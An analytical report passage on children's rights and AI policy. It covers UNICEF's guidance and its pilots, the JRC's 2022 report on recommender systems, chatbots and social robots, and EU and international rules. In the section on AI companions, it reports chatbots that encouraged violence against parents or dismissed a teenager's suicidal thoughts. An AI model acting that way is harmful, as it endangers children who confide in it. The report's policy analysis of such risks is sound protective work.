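The pilot is a good argument for letting companies take part, but not for leaving the assessment to them. Honda could keep building the modules while researchers with no stake in Haru tested whether children understood the explanations, used the camera switch and kept control of their stories. The lack of an outside test matters more because the JRC's 2022 report later used the pilot as an example.

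### Version 3 and AI companions

The pilots had little effect on the wording of the guidance. Vosloo said in 2023 that it "didn't really change so much" after the eight case studies, and that UNICEF was relieved to have apparently got it right the first time. He also offered another explanation, that the guidance is almost at the level of principles because a global organisation has to write for every country, while the people using it want details. The second explanation is more convincing, because a pilot can hardly disprove a requirement as general as "ensure safety". The lack of changes therefore does not show that the requirements were right.

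Version 3 of UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, issued in 2025, has ten requirements. It keeps most of the old list, including fairness and explainability, and adds children's "best interests" to the requirement on development and well-being. The old requirement to inform governments and businesses no longer appears under that name. Two requirements take its place, one for responsible AI practice that respects human and child rights and another, now first on the list, for regulation, oversight and compliance. The guidance is still not binding, but it now calls on governments to supervise AI, not only to understand it.

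Version 3 also has new material on AI-generated sexual abuse images, child labour in the AI supply chain, environmental damage and armed conflict. UNICEF attributes the update to children's growing use of AI, changes in regulation and rapid technical advances such as generative AI. It lists the inputs as expert advice, consultations, peer review and new evidence, including a twelve-country study of children and their carers. It does not list the pilots, but it still directs readers to the case studies as examples of how to apply the guidance.

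Vosloo said that the Scottish government had asked the Alan Turing Institute, another pilot partner, to consult children about AI. But Scotland had adopted UNICEF's guidance in its AI strategy in March 2021, as he explained in Global Issues' *Digital Child's Play* (2021). That was months before UNICEF published the case studies, so the pilots cannot have led to Scotland's decision to adopt the guidance.

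The addition closest to the Haru work concerns AI companions, chatbots that act as a child's friend or confidant. Firmino and Vosloo (2025) warn in *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* that many lack proper safeguards, and cite reports of bots encouraging violence against parents or dismissing a teenager's suicidal thoughts. UNICEF's *Responsible AI for Children and Young People* lists emotional dependency on companions as a new risk. The girl who missed Pepper had shown mild attachment in 2021, after 13 days with a robot she controlled by pressing buttons.

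AI companions also reach far more children than Haru has. In UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026), one in ten children had turned to AI for advice about something that worried them. The children who helped design Haru had asked for a promise that what they said would not be shared. Such a promise would also help a child typing to a chatbot, while a camera switch would do little. UNICEF's 2026 brief *When AI becomes a friend* reports that few countries have adopted rules specifically for chatbots and calls for regulators to prevent harm instead of reacting to it.

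## The 2022 report on AI and the rights of the child

The Haru pilot applied UNICEF's guidance to one robot. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child*, which the JRC published in June 2022, covered AI more widely and proposed what researchers and policymakers should work on next. Charisi and colleagues thought academics, officials and companies were mostly following separate agendas, often without meaningfully involving children.

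### How the report was made

The report began with existing policy, including the UN convention and work by UNICEF, the OECD, UNESCO, the engineers' association IEEE, the Council of Europe and the European Commission. These bodies broadly agreed about risks and opportunities but had different priorities. The OECD concentrated on education and IEEE on good practice in industry. None explicitly discussed how scientific evidence had shaped its decisions. General AI policy also tended to overlook children. A Council of Europe tool that maps more than 500 AI documents did not list "child", "children" or "youth" among the frequent concepts.

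Ten young people then met JRC researchers online on 15 and 16 April 2021. Eight teenagers in Spain held their own two workshops and sent in a written contribution. The 18 participants came from nine European countries and were aged 14 to 20, so a few were legally adults. Stéphane Chaudron and Rosanna Di Gioia, two of the report's authors, presented the participants' views in a companion report, *Young people's views and perspectives* (2022).

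The online participants had all been youth ambassadors for internet safety, and probably knew more about data collection than most teenagers. They wanted developers to assess risks to children before releasing a product. They also wanted services to display a notice when they use AI, as websites do for cookies. Cookie notices are a doubtful model, since they also complained about compulsory cookies and about privacy statements that children cannot understand. The participants said little about robots, which they still regarded as science fiction.

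Three online workshops for adults followed in November and December 2021, with eight outside experts, eight JRC researchers and seven EU policymakers. The experts came from fields including law, robotics and developmental psychology. They had commented on a draft of the report and heard the results of the youth workshops, so they were partly responding to that work.

Charisi and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were small, that they heard from no young children and that the participants gave a Northern and Western view. They also left out industry. The workshop participants wanted companies to help test AI in real settings but worried about conflicting aims. Yet the report's main example of children's participation is the Haru pilot with Honda.

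Later consultations have been broader. *Children's perspectives on their best interests and AI* (Özkul and Vosloo, 2025) describes UNICEF's work with children aged 10 to 17 in seven countries, including India, Sierra Leone and Uganda. More than 1,100 children from 49 countries contributed to the 5Rights Foundation's *Me & AI*. Younger children are harder to consult on policy, but the JRC's robot experiments had involved children as young as five.

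### Recommender systems, conversational agents and robots

Charisi and colleagues reviewed research on recommender systems, conversational agents and social robots. Children already used these technologies, and there was some evidence about their effects. They left out smart toys, software that analyses pupils' learning and tools that detect child sexual abuse online. In the review of each technology, the feature that makes it useful to children also creates one of its main risks.

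A recommender system picks items from a large collection, such as videos or books. It may suggest what similar users liked, or items that resemble a child's earlier choices. This can help children find material in a collection too big to search and can match schoolwork to a pupil's needs. But a system based on similarity may keep showing a child the same kind of thing. Filters only partly protect children from harmful content. They sometimes block suitable pages because of a misleading word, and most focus on sexual content and overlook hate speech, bullying or violence.

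A conversational agent exchanges speech or text with its user, which can help children who are too young to write or who have dyslexia. The report describes the traditional design as five modules in sequence, which turn speech into text, interpret it, decide what to do, compose a reply and speak it aloud. Children cause difficulties at most of these steps, because they have higher voices, make up words and need simpler answers, and because a small child should not be able to buy things online. The ease of talking to such a system also encourages children to trust it too much, because they tend to see it as a friend.

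Some harms are hard to predict from a product's design. Parents of girls named Alexa asked Amazon to change the word that wakes its Alexa speaker because other children were bullying their daughters.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after the report came out. In such chatbots, a single language model does most of the interpreting, deciding and replying. Developers therefore have no separate decision module in which to write rules for young users, and depend more on training the model and filtering its inputs and outputs. The report's account of where these systems fail children is partly out of date, because current chatbots handle children's grammar much better and fluent answers that are wrong or harmful are now a greater concern.

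The warning about overtrust is more relevant than it was in 2022. The *Statement from Children and Young People*, published by the UNICEF-hosted youth partnership Generation Unlimited, lists dependence on chatbots for learning and an emerging reliance on AI for emotional support among young people's concerns. Participants in the 2021 JRC workshop had described voice assistants as fun, easy and practical. The 2022 report also lists reducing depression and anxiety among the opportunities conversational agents offer children, but the trial it cites involved young adults, so it is weak evidence for leaving a distressed child with a chatbot.

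Social robots can support social learning, for example by practising a language with a child, but the sensors that make this possible can also record the child's home. Charisi and colleagues point out that warning children not to share sensitive information with a connected robot limits their freedom of expression.

### AI minimisation and the choice not to use AI

The reviews and workshops led to an agenda with three parts.

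| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Requirements | AI minimisation, valuable purpose and sustainability; transparency, explainability and accountability; inclusion and non-discrimination; privacy, data protection and safety; respect for children's agency |
| Methods | Anticipation, evaluation and monitoring; collaboration between the groups involved; children's participation; balancing conflicting rights |
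| Main knowledge gaps | Effects on cognition, development and play; empowerment through education; age verification and systems suited to a child's development |

Much of this overlaps with UNICEF's guidance, but AI minimisation is less familiar. The name comes from data minimisation, the principle in EU law that an organisation should collect only the personal data it needs. Under AI minimisation, developers and schools would use AI only for tasks necessary for a valuable purpose. One reason is environmental, because data centres use a lot of energy. Davinia Hernández-Leo of Universitat Pompeu Fabra, one of the invited experts, adds an educational reason. She argues that software that helps pupils manage their own learning is useful at first but should fade out when they can manage without it. The 2020 Haru experiment illustrates her point, since Sophie's perfect scores depended on the robot's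 suggestions.

Deciding which purposes are valuable is hard. Charisi and colleagues leave this to further research, and in the meantime the maker of almost any children's product could claim a valuable purpose. Elsewhere in the report they come closer to a usable test, proposing that developers start with a problem children have and ask whether AI is a good way to solve it. A school could apply this test by comparing an AI tutor with extra teaching at the same cost. The JRC may find it harder to press for such restraint now that HUMAINT aims to support the EU's push for AI adoption.

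Charisi and colleagues also say that children should be able to opt out of AI and still have equal opportunities to develop. A pupil who declined an AI tutor would then be entitled to equally good teaching without it. This standard is demanding because a school might have to pay for both, but without an equal alternative the pupil would have little real choice. The young people in the 2021 workshop doubted that anyone their age could stay off the apps their friends used, or refuse data collection and still use them.

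Policymakers could easily miss this proposal. It appears in the chapter on the expert workshops, but the report's summary and conclusions mention only children's conscious interaction with AI and the need for research on agency. *Examining artificial intelligence technologies through the lens of children's rights* (2022), the Joint Research Centre's news article announcing the report, lists four requirements and omits agency.

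### When children's rights conflict

Charisi and colleagues give several examples of conflicts between rights. Keeping children away from AI to protect their privacy could exclude them from public debate. AI used to make the internet safer for them and software that adapts lessons to each pupil could both require large-scale data collection and profiling. Charisi and colleagues call on policymakers to define "the correct degree of compromise" but give no rule for finding it.

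Victoria Baines of Bournemouth University, an invited expert who had worked in online child protection for years, describes how a change in EU rules hindered the detection of child sexual abuse material. In December 2020, rules on confidential communications began to cover messaging and web-based email, which prohibited the main method that social media platforms used to scan for such material. Reports from the largest US platforms to the EU fell by 58%, according to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The fall reflected reduced detection rather than a decline in abuse, and lawmakers had to pass a temporary exemption.

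Baines notes that more monitoring can have drawbacks. She points out that people regard some child-monitoring tools as "stalkerware" when used on adults. Monitoring tools often look for behaviour that is risky but legal, and removing every risk may leave children less able to cope with unwanted experiences.

The other invited experts offer no common rule either. Valerie Verdoodt, of Ghent University's law and technology group, favours precaution, acting on scientific signs of danger without waiting for certainty. She also argues that children and parents should not bear sole responsibility for understanding AI. Hernández-Leo warns that preventing children from using AI can itself harm their rights. Giovanna Mascheroni of the Catholic University of Milan mentions criticism that Article 8 of the EU's data protection regulation, on children's consent, may conflict with children's rights to information,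 association and play. Precaution is useful when a harm is uncertain, but it cannot settle cases where either choice would restrict a right.

General Comment 25, which the report reviews, already offered a partial rule. Under the UN committee's tests of necessity and proportionality, anyone proposing a restriction would have to justify it and consider a milder one. For example, a platform that could find abuse images by matching them against known ones would need a further reason to have AI read all of a child's conversations. These tests leave room for disagreement, but they would have helped policymakers more than a general call for balance.

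### Comparing the groups' priorities

The report also compares the priorities of policymakers, researchers and young people. Charisi and colleagues sorted the material by subject, using 28 questions from policymakers, 22 from the expert discussions and 35 topics from the youth workshops. Policymakers and young people emphasised education, while researchers gave more weight to cognition and development. Both adult groups made inclusion a priority, but the young people did not. Explainability mattered to researchers and young people but came last for policymakers.

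These differences are uncertain because the counts behind them are small. The figures 28, 22 and 35 are numbers of questions and topics, although the report at one point describes them as numbers of participants. Seven policymakers attended the workshops. If they wrote all 28 questions, they averaged four each, and one person's special interest could have changed the order of the subjects. The policymakers' top three subjects received seven, seven and six questions, and explainability received one (3.6%).

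Three of the 22 expert questions concerned explainability, compared with one of the 28 policymaker questions. If the 50 questions had been divided at random between the two groups, policymakers would have received at most one of the four explainability questions about 22% of the time, so chance could easily account for the gap. Charisi and colleagues suggest that policymakers may prefer subjects with more established findings, but the gap is based on too few questions to require that explanation.

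The sorting also hides some of what the young people said. Inclusion was not listed among their priorities, but they had stressed the needs of disabled and vulnerable people and pointed out that AI tools could help students with dyslexia or impaired sight. Charisi and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were very small and that the participants' backgrounds influenced the results. The comparison therefore does not reliably rank each group's priorities, though it does give a reason to ask each group what it wants.

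### Guidelines for conversational agents

Later work covered many of the same subjects, though the report may not have influenced it. In *Guidelines to Develop Trustworthy Conversational Agents for Children*, Escobar-Planas, Gómez and Martínez-Hinarejos (2022) tried to tell developers which problems to tackle first. Escobar-Planas and Gómez had also worked on the JRC report, so the guidelines continue the same group's research.

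They started from a checklist of 69 questions that an expert group had written for the Commission. Four experts rated how often each question applied (likelihood) and how much it mattered (impact) on a scale from 1 to 3. They did this separately for children and for conversational agents, then met to discuss their disagreements. Escobar-Planas and colleagues combined the average ratings:

Risk = likelihood × impact

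Total risk = risk for children × risk for conversational agents

The highest possible total is 81. Human agency came first with 54.24, followed by privacy with 37.78. Environmental well-being scored only 6.67 because the experts gave its likelihood the minimum of 1, although they gave its impact on children the maximum of 3. The scores are therefore a guide to which checklist questions deserve attention, not a measure of a child's chance of harm. Small differences between scores mean little because only four experts gave ratings.

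The experts also wanted developers to involve children, parents and teachers in design and testing. They said children's participation should be meaningful and entertaining, because children must not work.

### International standards and the EU AI Act

Evidence of the report's influence is clearer at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The 5Rights Foundation prepared a concept note, *Feasibility, timeliness and pertinence of elaborating a Child rights impact assessment tool* (2024), for the organisation's children's rights committee. Companies and public bodies would use the proposed tool to check how an AI system affects each of a child's rights, from the system's design to its withdrawal. The tool resembles the evaluation toolkits that the JRC report had recommended. The note cites the report, but as one overview among many publications, so the citation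 is only modest evidence of influence.

The committee's work plan called for the tool to be adopted by the end of 2025. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2026), which covers the committee's June 2026 session, does not record that the tool was adopted.

UNICEF, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child and other bodies signed the ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* in November 2025. The ITU is the UN agency for digital technologies. Like the JRC report, the statement raises concern about AI's environmental impact. It also calls for children to take part in design and, in response to the rise of chatbots, for safeguards against "unhealthy emotional attachment" to AI that mimics human interaction. Its notes cite UNICEF's 2021 guidance but not the JRC report.

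When children's rights seem to compete, the signatories want states to "follow due process" in determining the child's best interests, but this does not settle what states should decide. The statement also calls for parents' informed consent before AI systems collect children's data, whereas General Comment 25 says that online counselling should not require parental consent. A government regulating an AI counselling service for teenagers would have to reconcile the two.

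Unlike these documents, the EU's AI Act puts binding duties on companies. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year before the JRC report, and the proposal already required companies to consider children when managing the risks of high-risk systems. The JRC said in 2022 that its findings would support the proposed Act, but this does not show that the findings changed the text.

The Council of Europe note summarises what the final Act says about children. The Act's introductory recitals mention the UN convention and General Comment 25. Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, and Article 7 makes age a factor in deciding which further systems count as high-risk. Under Article 9, providers of high-risk systems must consider whether those systems may harm people under 18. But the note criticises the Act for not using children's rights to classify systems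 as high-risk, and for not including risks to children among the "systemic" risks of general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots.

The Article 5 ban has applied since February 2025, but the Article 9 duty does not yet apply. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as assessing students, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already under EU safety law, which can include toys. The amendment also banned AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. Even after 2028, Article 9 will not cover companion chatbots or robots that do not count as high-risk.
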